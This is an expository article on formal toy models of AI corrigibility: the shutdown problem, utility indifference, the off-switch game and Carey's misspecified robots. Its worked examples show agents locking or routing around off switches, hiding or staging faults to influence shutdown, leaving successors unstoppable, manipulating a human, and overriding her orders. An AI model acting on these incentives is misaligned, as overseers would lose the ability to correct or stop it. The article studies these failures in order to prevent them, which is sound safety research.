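# Toy models of corrigibility: the shutdown problem, the off-switch game and what they can teach

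## 2015: the shutdown problem as a small formal model

An AI system is *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Most software is trivially corrigible because it cannot foresee being stopped, let alone prevent it. Corrigibility becomes a concern when a system is autonomous and intelligent enough to disable its off switch or talk people out of using it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed corrigibility as a research goal in 2014 and expressed part of it as a small mathematical model.

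The worry behind the model comes from a standard way of describing a goal-directed agent. A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Because the results of actions are usually uncertain, the agent compares actions by *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot's utility is 10 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it doesn't. If there is an even chance that someone switches the robot off on the way, its expected utility is 5. Locking the panel over its switch would reduce its utility by 1 but guarantee delivery, raising its expected utility to 9, so a robot that maximises expected utility would lock the panel.

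That sum contains no term for survival. Arbital's encyclopaedia article *Utility indifference* makes the same point about an agent that produces paperclips. The agent would resist being switched off only because it expects fewer paperclips afterwards. If it could rewrite its own code, it would remove a shutdown routine for the same reason.

The probabilities in such a sum are the agent's own, and they change with evidence. A *prior* is the probability the agent gives to something before it considers new evidence, and a *posterior* is its probability afterwards. If the robot's prior for a shutdown is 0.5 and it then sees an engineer walking towards the switch, its posterior might be 0.9. An agent can also work out in advance what its posterior would be after each possible observation, which will matter for a coin toss discussed later.

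The delivery robot is a *toy model*, a very simple and strongly idealised model that isolates one mechanism and is not meant to predict a real system. Philosophers of science disagree about what people can learn from such models. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, argue that some of them explain how a phenomenon actually comes about. A model of the Sun and one planet leaves out every other body, but astronomers can add the missing bodies using Newtonian mechanics, the well-confirmed theory the model belongs to. Other toy models have no such theory behind them, and some of these show only how the phenomenon could come about. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents of two colours live on a grid and each moves if fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. The agents soon end up in blocks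 of a single colour. The model shows that segregation can arise without strongly racist attitudes, but not whether it arose that way in Chicago. The robot with the locked panel is best read in the same way. It shows that resistance to shutdown can arise in an agent with no drive to survive, but not whether any actual machine works like that.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) used a toy model to ask whether any utility function could remove the incentive to interfere with shutdown. Under their broad, informal definition, a corrigible agent at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems. The *shutdown problem* is the narrower task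 of designing an agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the order, and otherwise does its job.

Soares et al. state twice that they do not expect to use these techniques to fit a literal shutdown button to a real agent. The button stands in for correction in general. In the online resources to a MIRI book, which Raemon (2025) reposted as *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, the writers half wish they had not framed the problem as normal operation against shutdown. They wanted an agent that would let one more yes-or-no observation about people change its preferences.

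Soares and colleagues reject the idea of leaving the agent's goal alone and adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. They argue that an agent whose goal still favours deception would search for ways to influence its programmers that the definition of "deception" misses, and they would rather have a system that never runs such a search. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by building a small refrigerator into it. They also briefly express doubt that making the agent uncertain about its own utility function would be enough.

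### Three steps and two utility functions

The model has three time steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2, which may be to shut down. The model can represent manipulation because the probability of a press depends on a1, which might be ordinary work or a lie to the programmers. The agent plans backwards, finding the best second action for each first action and observation, then choosing the first action with the highest expected utility.

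The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first stab at writing down what they want, and they do not trust it. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic to take U_S as given. An agent halfway through putting up a building may endanger people if it abandons its heavy machinery at once, and if it first dismantles everything it has begun, parts of it must go on running for days. Suppose, though, that someone has settled all that. The task is then to combine U_N and U_S into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

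1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

### What shutdown should pay

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. After a press, the agent gets a fixed utility c for shutting down and a lower utility for continuing. This satisfies the first desideratum for any c, but whether it satisfies the second and third depends on how large c is.

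Some numbers show how. Suppose the default first action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the probability of a press is 0.5. The agent has two alternatives, each of which lowers the 10 to 9. One cuts the probability of a press to 0.1, say by hiding a fault from the programmers. The other raises it to 0.9, say by staging a fault. The expected utilities are:

- default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c
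- preventing the press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- causing the press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c = 0.9 + 0.9c

Preventing beats the default if the shutdown payoff c is below 7.75 (0.4c < 3.1), and causing beats it if c is above 10.25 (0.4c > 4.1).

| Payoff for shutdown (c) | Default | Prevent | Cause | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | prevent |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | default |
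| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | default |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 | cause |

Soares and colleagues prove the general versions as Theorems 1 and 2. If an otherwise worse action lowers the probability of a press, U favours that action whenever the payoff for shutdown is low enough. If an otherwise worse action raises the probability, U favours it whenever the payoff is high enough. The second case is dangerous even though the agent ends up switched off, because people press such a button when a system alarms them. An agent that cannot reach its own button, and for which shutdown has a high payoff, has a reason to do something harmful enough that they press it.

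The safe range for c in the example, 7.75 to 10.25, extends further below 10 than above it because manipulation reduces the agent's utility only when nobody presses the button. An agent that prevents the press nearly always incurs this loss, while one that causes the press seldom does. If the loss is k instead of 1, the range runs from 10 − 2.25k to 10 + 0.25k. It is 9.775 to 10.025 when k is 0.1, and 9.9775 to 10.0025 when k is 0.01. As k approaches 0, the range narrows to exactly 10. Since k presumably shrinks as agents get more capable, c would have to be set more precisely for more capable agents.

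The proofs use a deliberately crude notion of manipulation, as the paper acknowledges. It also covers an agent that takes extra trouble to make a subagent corrigible, if doing so reassures the programmers and makes them less likely to press the button. The results aren't specific to buttons. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an informal companion to the paper, derives them from casino bets. A gambler who could win either a large prize or a small one will give up a little of either for a big enough increase in the odds of the large one. The gambler is indifferent to the odds only if the two prizes are equal.

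### Utility indifference

Shutdown should therefore give the agent exactly as much utility as continuing would. Assigning a fixed utility to shutdown won't maintain this balance, because the value of continuing keeps changing. If an initially indifferent agent wins a lottery, it now has a reason to avoid shutdown, and if it suffers a setback, it has a reason to get its button pressed.

*Utility indifference*, a method from Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, one of the four authors of the 2015 paper, lets the compensation follow these changes. It pays the agent a compensating amount on shutdown, so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing it. In the three-step model the combined utility is U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a1) if somebody does, where

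f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

Here E is the expected value, given the first action a1 and the condition after the bar. The first term is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. The second is a penalty equal to the utility it expects from shutdown itself. On average, the agent therefore receives the same utility after a press as the U_N it would expect without one.

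Suppose that shutdown has utility 3 in the example. After the default action, f is 10 − 3 = 7, so a press yields 3 + 7 = 10, the same as no press. After either manipulative action, f is 9 − 3 = 6, so a press yields 9, also the same as no press. The default is therefore worth 10 and the manipulations 9, however they affect the probability of a press. These totals would be the same if shutdown had utility 300. The agent still shuts down on command (Theorem 3), because f depends only on the first action and so adds the same amount to the utility of every possible second action.

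The method's drawback is that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were convinced that nobody will press the button (Theorem 5). Both branches are worth the same, the expected U_N given no press, so that is all the first action can improve. The *Pedagogical Guide* illustrates this with a gambler who divides 100 dollars between a red box and a blue one. A coin toss decides which box the gambler gets, but the attendant promises to top up the blue box until it matches the red. The gambler therefore puts all the money in the red box, as if the blue one could never come up.

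This causes trouble with a shutdown button, but it is not a fault for every purpose. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists "effective disbelief", in which an agent acts as if some event could never happen, among the goals designers may pursue with these methods.

### Successors and a coin toss

Suppose an agent is about to write the control software for some construction machinery and can include a routine that halts the machines safely on command. Under U_N, the project is worth 10 without the routine and 9.99 with it, since the routine takes a moment to write. If somebody presses the button, U_S gives 0 if the machinery halts and −1,000 if it keeps running. The correction term is then 9.99 for the safe version and 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 for the unsafe one. After a press, the safe version yields 9.99 and the unsafe version yields −1,000 + 1,010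 = 10, so the agent leaves the routine out. The correction for the unsafe version is larger by 1,000.01, which covers the damage of 1,000 and the 0.01 the agent saved by not writing the routine.

The numbers are only an illustration, but Soares and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that the agent takes any gain under U_N, however small the gain and however large the harm under U_S. It therefore won't give up any U_N to keep its successors stoppable, so the fourth desideratum fails. It also won't give up any U_N to make a shutdown careful rather than careless. For example, an AI system that coordinates a fleet of drones (the *Pedagogical Guide*'s case) has no reason to sacrifice any U_N to make sure that the drones would land rather than fall in a shutdown.

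Soares and colleagues think this failure is the harder one to repair, because it follows from the fifth desideratum taken literally. A true U_N-maximiser would also take the extra 0.01. Someone therefore has to decide how much effort an agent should put into staying stoppable. An agent with no limit might use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's version of the method avoids this failure, but that his agents still act as if they held false beliefs and so accept bad gambles.

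A coin toss is enough to show the other failure. Let U_N be 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. An indifferent agent scores each option by the expected value of U_N given that the button is not pressed. If it only watches, an unpressed button carries no information about the coin, so the probability of heads stays at 0.5 and the score is 5. If it builds the arm, an unpressed button means that the coin landed heads, so the probability of heads is 1 and the score is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds and only makes the agent shut down half the time.

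In the coin example, this behavior looks more silly than dangerous. But by the same calculation, an agent that can arrange for the button to be pressed in all but the best outcome would favor wild gambles. An agent that cannot reach the button might commit itself to some destructive act after every disappointing outcome, so that the programmers press the button. The agent can also have an incentive to prevent shutdown. If the programmers tend to shut it down whenever things go very well according to U_N, it gains by changing that tendency. Indifference therefore fails to secure the second and third desiderata, as it was meant to do.

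In the *Pedagogical Guide*'s version of this part, the attendant fixes the compensation at 50 dollars and then uncovers the coin, and the gambler who sees tails lunges for the button. This is the lottery problem again, and the designers can remove it by recomputing the compensation after every observation, as the full method requires. Recomputing does not stop the agent from building the arm, because the agent does that before there is anything to observe.

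### Attempts at repair

Soares and colleagues traced the mistake to the agent treating "nobody pressed the button" as evidence about the coin, then picking the action that makes this evidence look best. They compared this reasoning to evidential decision theory, which the philosopher David Lewis criticized for promoting "an irrational policy of managing the news". They suggested using counterfactual reasoning instead, but left the details to future work.

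A counterfactual reasoner considers what would happen if an outside intervention set the button to "unpressed" and left everything else alone, including the coin, rather than what it would learn from an unpressed button. The probability of heads then stays at 0.5 whether or not the agent builds the arm. Both options score 5, so if building the arm lowers the score even slightly, the agent won't build it.

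Having the agent treat the probability of a press as fixed is not enough without the causal intervention. Suppose the agent acts as if that probability were always 0.25, but still conditions on the button in the ordinary way. Arbital describes how such an agent would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and behave as though it now had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

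Commenters on a forum post by So8res (2014), *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, had worked out a repair of this kind before the 2015 workshop met. So8res is Soares, and FAI stands for "friendly AI". Soares rewrote one proposal as a two-part utility function. The agent gets the utility of the branch it is in, plus the utility it would have expected if an intervention had set the button the other way. Shutdown behaviour now counts even if nobody presses the button. In the construction example, the safe software scores 9.99 + 0 and the unsafe software 10 − 1,000, so the agent gives the machines their halting routine. Soares wrote that the method seemed to fulfil all the desiderata, but that he was not yet too confident in it.

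He was right to hold back, because in the same discussion Armstrong described a deal that the agent would accept at a loss. The agent gives up 1 unit of U_N now and receives 2 if the button counts as unpressed. The programmers are certain to press the button, so the agent would lose 1 unit. But it evaluates U_N in an imagined world where the button is unpressed and the deal gains it 1 unit, so it accepts. Soares agreed that the agent is "blackmailable", but found that its choice depends on how the deal is worded. It accepts if the return depends on the button variable in its model. It refuses if the return depends on what people physically do, because it can then imagine them pressing the button while the variable is set to "not pressed".

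Arbital records a more general suspicion that, under causal rules like this one, an agent that cuts the button off from its causes may end up giving very low probability to the world it lives in. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* later tried to show that the difficulty extends beyond one formula. Its result is that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy even a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown and also rank bets sanely when those bets leave the event's probability unchanged.

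The repair deals with the coin, but MIRI's writers still regarded the shutdown problem as unsolved in the 2025 resources that Raemon reposted. They recall workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, at which nobody had a really good idea.

Carey and Everitt (2023) compare the methods in *Human Control*. They call the causal version "causal indifference" and trace it to a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor. They say it improves on the original because the agent prepares for instructions it might receive and refrains from building subagents that nobody can stop. Neither version gives the agent a reason to keep the human properly informed.

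In the counterexample, a person is equally likely to want an AI system to shut down or to continue. If the system does not manipulate her, she asks for shutdown exactly when she wants it. If it does, she may fail to ask. Manipulation also slightly increases the system's reward under its ordinary objective. An indifferent system of either kind manipulates her and then faithfully obeys her instruction. Her expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the system had shut itself down at once. The system gains nothing from changing her instruction. It manipulates her for the small extra reward, and its indifference to what she says gives it no reason not to.

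## 2016 to 2017: an uncertain robot and the off-switch game

An agent built on utility indifference gets compensation for a shutdown but learns nothing from it. Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, instead modelled a robot that learns from being switched off. People usually switch a robot off because it is about to do something they don't want, so a robot whose job is to serve them should treat a shutdown as evidence about their wishes. Soares and colleagues had doubted that uncertainty about the utility function would be enough. The Berkeley model combines that uncertainty with a human whose behaviour can reduce it.

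### A reward function that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the framework behind the model. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot that watches a woman every morning can learn that she values coffee, but if it adopted her reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and it has to learn what that reward is.

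A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot. Its definition lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions, and a discount factor for later rewards. Both players receive the same reward, given by a function that depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants. θ and the starting state are drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the human observes θ. At each step both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the reward. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls such games *assistance games*. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell used that name for a broader class, with CIRL as its simplest case.

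The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot her preferences. In one of the 2016 examples, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The robot's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, but the robot infers a clear preference and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

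Uncertainty about θ affects the robot's behaviour only while the robot can still learn about θ. After the human's turn in this example, the robot does best to act on the average θ in its posterior, as if it were sure of that value. Russell makes the general point that designers can replace an uncertain objective with its average unless more evidence about it might arrive. An off switch that a human controls can supply such evidence.

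### One round, three options

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, reduce CIRL to a single round. The robot is considering one action, a, which has utility U_a for the human. She knows U_a but cannot write her utility function down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U_a. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing her (disabling the switch is one way to do so). It can switch itself off, which has utility 0. Or it can *defer*, written w(a): it proposes the action, and she either allows it or switches the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff:

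| Robot's choice | Human would switch it off | Human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Defer, w(a) | 0 | U_a |
| Act at once, a | U_a | U_a |
| Switch itself off, s | 0 | 0 |

In the game, the robot decides whether the human has any say. Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan that the game is meant to measure a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the robot must be able to bypass it.

The *incentive to defer*, Δ, is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the better of the other two options:

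Δ = E[π(U_a) U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

Here π(U_a) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U_a to her.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about what the booking is worth to her is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10, while switching off has 0. If Rob defers by asking Alice, she approves the booking whenever it is worth at least 0 to her. She approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so deferring has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. Δ is therefore 18 − 10 = 8, which equals the 0.4 probability of a bad booking times the average loss of 20 that her refusal prevents.

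If the range were −60 to 40 instead, booking would be worth −10 and Rob's best alternative to deferring would be to switch itself off. Deferring would still be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8. Unlike some of the agents in the 2015 model, the robot in this game therefore has no reason to cause its own shutdown.

Now suppose that lightning, rather than Alice, switches Rob off 40 per cent of the time, regardless of the hotel. Rob goes ahead as often as before, but waiting is now worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the bookings that lightning prevents are no worse on average than the others. In general, if a random event allows the action with probability p, deferring is worth pE[U_a]. This lies between the payoffs for acting and switching off, so deferring can tie with the better option but never beat it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the indifference results of 2015. Hadfield-Menell told Filan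 that the agent in the earlier model cannot acquire more information about utility.

### Why the robot asks

Theorem 1 concerns a rational human, who allows the action exactly when U_a is at least 0. Δ is then never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability both to the action being good for her and to its being bad. The formula becomes

Δ = min{E[U_a | U_a > 0] Pr(U_a > 0), E[−U_a | U_a < 0] Pr(U_a < 0)}.

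The first quantity is the robot's gain from deferring rather than switching itself off, and the second is its gain from deferring rather than acting at once. In the hotel example, they are 18 and 8. Neither can be negative, because a rational human blocks only bad actions.

This holds even if the robot is confident. Neth shifts Rob's range to −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But the incentive to ask has shrunk from 8 to 0.5, and the game leaves out any downside to asking. If the delay lowered Alice's payoff by 1, Rob would book without asking her.

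Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning as exactly analogous to the theorem that information has non-negative expected value. I. J. Good proved a well-known version in 1967, showing that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence before it decides. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to another forerunner from 1931. Suppose an agent is about to learn which of several possibilities E is true. Then

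Σ p(E) × (expected utility of the best action given E) ≥ expected utility of the best action now.

Free evidence cannot lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent could ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule for moving from prior to posterior. "Free" also means that learning leaves the agent's options and utilities unchanged.

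As Neth points out, deferring does change Rob's options, because he cannot book the hotel once Alice has refused. This makes no difference if Alice is perfectly rational, since her refusal proves that the booking would be bad, but it matters if her answers can be misleading.

Under Corollary 1, a robot that is certain of U_a has nothing to learn from the human, so deferring is optimal only if she is perfectly rational, and even then it is only as good as the robot's own best choice. If Rob is sure that the hotel is worth 10 and Alice approves such hotels 95 per cent of the time, asking is worth 9.5 and booking is worth 10. A conventional agent that takes its reward function for granted has the same certainty, so it has an incentive to disable its switch whenever the human might make a mistake.

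Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a robot that knew the human's utility function could need an off switch, because it might lack some fact that she knows and so choose an action that she can see would be disastrous.

### Humans who make mistakes

To allow for human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce a *noisily rational* human, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Her probability of allowing the action is

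π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β)).

The parameter β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her answers approach a coin toss. At β = 10 she refuses an action worth 10 to her about 27 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 gives

Δ = σ² E[π̇] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π̇ is the derivative of π, the rate at which the probability of approval rises with U_a, and E[π̇] is its average over the robot's belief. Pr(C) is the probability of a *correction*, C, in which the human overrides the robot's best guess by refusing an action for which μ is positive or allowing one for which μ is negative.

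The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random, like lightning. The first is what it expects to gain because they don't. That gain is larger if the robot is more uncertain (σ²) or if the human's answers follow her interests more closely (E[π̇]). For a belief with mean 5 and standard deviation 10, the terms work out as follows:

| Human's error, β | σ² E[π̇] | \|μ\| Pr(C) | Δ | The robot's choice |
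|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | defer |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | indifferent |
| 20 | 1.2 | 2.2 | −1.0 | act at once |
| Infinite (coin toss) | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | act at once |

The two terms cancel when β = σ²/(2|μ|), which is 10 here. This threshold comes from comparing a possible gain of u with an equal loss. The robot's prior favours the gain by odds of exp(2μu/σ²), and a refusal multiplies the odds of the loss by exp(u/β). If β is below the threshold, the refusal outweighs the prior for every u. The robot therefore defers only if a refusal would convince it that the action was bad.

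Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car is fairly sure that it should drive on (μ is positive and σ is small), and the toddler's β is very high. Giving the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, and a car that follows the model would not provide one. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell extended the point to adults, who need time to understand what is happening on the road before they can take over.

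Filan called this "calculated deference" and was uneasy about it because the system might be wrong about what people want. The toddler example is persuasive because toddlers are poor judges of driving. But in the game the robot uses its own model to judge who is reliable, so it would also take the switch away from an adult it wrongly considered unreliable.

Normal beliefs and this particular pattern of error make the mathematics easy, but they are often unrealistic. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions. They represent a human who makes mistakes as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability p that the action is good for her, its average utility g if it is good and b if it is bad, and her probabilities of deciding correctly in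 the two cases, r₁ and r₂. Acting at once and deferring are worth

- act: pg + (1 − p)b
- defer: p r₁ g + (1 − p)(1 − r₂)b

In the hotel example, p is 0.6, g is 30 and b is −20. If Alice decides correctly 90 per cent of the time in both cases, asking is worth 16.2 − 0.8 = 15.4, which is more than the 10 from booking without asking. Rob would stop asking only if she were wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time.

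Wängberg and colleagues' characterisation holds for any belief, but not for every kind of human error, as they claim it does. Their formula for the value of deferring multiplies averages, which is correct only if the human's mistakes are unrelated to how good a good action is, or how bad a bad one is. A noisily rational human mostly misjudges actions that are only slightly good or bad, so the formula understates the value of deferring to her. The original expression E[π(U_a) U_a] gives the correct value for her under any belief.

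### The price of extra uncertainty

Uncertainty makes the robot defer, so a designer might be tempted to make it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary among customers, and the robot will receive a noisy signal of what this customer wants. The designer could keep the robot uncertain by programming it to treat the signal as noisier than it is.

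Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot's incentive to defer rises with its uncertainty, but that the robot is most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matches that of the correct posterior. They conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In the table above, a robot facing a human with β = 20 acts at once. If the designer doubled the robot's standard deviation to 20 and left the mean at 5, the threshold for β would rise from 10 to 40 and the robot would defer. If the original belief was correct, the customer would then get 1.0 less value on average. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from, so they expect incentives for oversight to be harder to create as decisions become more complex.

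"The Off-Switch Game" compares its game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model that stands in for many more complicated situations. Its central lesson, which Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues expected to generalise, is that an agent has reason to accept oversight if it is uncertain what people want and thinks they are good at choosing it. This was an argument for studying such agents, not a finished design. Hadfield-Menell later told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that building the systems of 2021 as solutions to them would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because those systems could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough.

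The paper also lists things the game leaves out, including a penalty for disabling the switch, a second human, and human uncertainty about the robot's plans. It leaves repeated play and errors in the robot's model to future work. Another important limitation is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If Rob could learn exactly what the hotel was worth to Alice by reading her messages, it could disable the switch, read them and then decide. This would be worth 18, the same as asking a perfectly rational Alice and more than asking one who sometimes makes mistakes.

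## 2017 to 2022: Carey's counterexamples and the replies

Before the off-switch game, Soares and colleagues described how an agent could be uncertain about its goal and still resist correction. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and leave it to find out what satisfies them. If it does something alarming, they expect to correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them. Its uncertainty about which drug to use does not extend to the programmers' mistake, which is in the rule that turns observations of people into a goal.

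In the off-switch game, that rule is correct by assumption. Ryan Carey, then a research fellow at MIRI, dropped this assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). He examined robots with a *model misspecification*, an error in their built-in assumptions that their learning cannot correct.

### Orders that a robot may disobey

Carey's games adapt the *supervision POMDP*, a model from Berkeley that Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In this model, a robot receives orders from a human and decides each time whether to follow them. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions over time in which part of the situation is hidden. As in CIRL, only the human knows the parameter θ that sets the reward, and the robot learns about it from her orders.

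If the robot has the correct posterior for θ and acts on its mean, the human gets at least as much reward, on average, as she would from a robot that always obeyed, and more than that if some of her orders are bad. In simulations, the robot grew less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best.

Milli and colleagues also gave the robot wrong models of what the human cares about. Suppose a coffee-serving robot tracks price and temperature but not caffeine. A customer who pays extra for decaf will look irrational to it, and it may overrule her. In the simulations, robots that lacked a relevant feature obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They concluded that designers should err towards including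 more features in the model.

### A sign error

The robot in the Berkeley model knows the formula that connects θ to the reward. Carey's version allows the robot's formula to be wrong, and the robot never considers that it might be.

In the main game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A sound robot listens to the human, who knows θ, and picks the better option. But with probability 0.1 the robot has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead, so the risky option seems to be worth 2 or 54, both more than 1. The faulty robot assumes that the human gives the best order at least 99 per cent of the time, so it treats an order to take the safe option as one of her rare mistakes and takes the risky one anyway.

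In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The human loses 50 in each of these cases, or 2.5 in expectation. Even with the best possible orders, her expected payoff is 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05. Without the sign error it would be 1.5.

Carey then tried a series of remedies. The table shows what the human can expect from each.

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does | Human's expected payoff |
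|---|---|---|
| No shutdown option | goes ahead | −1.05 at best |
| Ordinary shutdown option | ignores the order | −1.05 at best |
| Hard-coded shutdown | stops on command | at least 0.9 |
| Hard-coded shutdown, with a way round the button | goes round | −1.05 at best |
| The same, with a large bonus for shutdown | shuts down, as does the sound robot | 0 |
| The same, with an indifference payment; going round costs 0.01 | stops on command | at least 0.9 |
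| The same, with an indifference payment; going round gains 0.01 | goes round | −1.05 at best |

An ordinary shutdown option lets the robot stop before it collects the risky payoff. The faulty robot compares the 0 it would get for stopping with 2 or 54, and carries on.

With shutdown hard-coded, the robot stops whenever the human orders it to. She can order the safe option first and a shutdown second. A sound robot follows her first order and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores it, reaches the button and stops with 0, so the average is 0.9. Carey wanted only to show that the human could end up better off. If she also let the robot go ahead whenever θ is 0, she would average 1.45.

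The gain disappears if the robot can reach the risky payoff without passing the button. The faulty robot expects the human to want it to continue, but it knows that she might order a shutdown by mistake. Bypassing the button has no downside for the robot and removes the small chance of a mistaken shutdown.

A designer might try rewarding the robot for shutting down. In the version for a 2018 conference, Carey sets this bonus at 100, which is more than the 54 the faulty robot expects. The faulty robot now shuts down, but so does the sound one, because the designer cannot limit the bonus to robots with an error nobody knows about. As a result, the human gets nothing.

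Utility indifference, the compensation method from 2015, looks better suited to the job. Carey tests a simple version that, on shutdown, gives the robot the utility it would have expected from continuing once it had reached the button. This makes the robot indifferent to being shut down there, but it may still prefer not to go there at all. If the detour lowers its utility by 0.01, it goes to the button and the human can stop it. If it can gain 0.01 by putting the button's hardware to some other use, it takes the detour. The 2015 agent that left out a halting routine to avoid losing 0.01 had the same weakness. Carey points out that the detour could also represent a robot removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown.

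The reward could instead equal what the robot would get by avoiding the button. The robot would then be indifferent, so nothing would determine what it did. If the human settled every tie, the robot would defer to her wherever it could shut down, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy. Carey left the problem unresolved.

### Why the 2017 theorem still holds

According to the off-switch theorem, an uncertain robot with a correct posterior gains by deferring to a rational human. The theorem does not cover Carey's faulty robot, whose posterior is incorrect and will stay incorrect however much evidence about θ it receives.

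The robot doesn't know whether going ahead is worth 2 or 54, a much wider gap than in most of the examples in the previous section. But it is certain that going ahead is not bad, so it has nothing to gain by deferring. Like the agent choosing between opiates and stimulants, it is uncertain, but not about whether it should act at all.

Even without a sign error, a robot would behave the same way if its prior gave θ = 1 zero probability. Carey argues that to be safe, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to rely on approximations, each of which could also contain an error.

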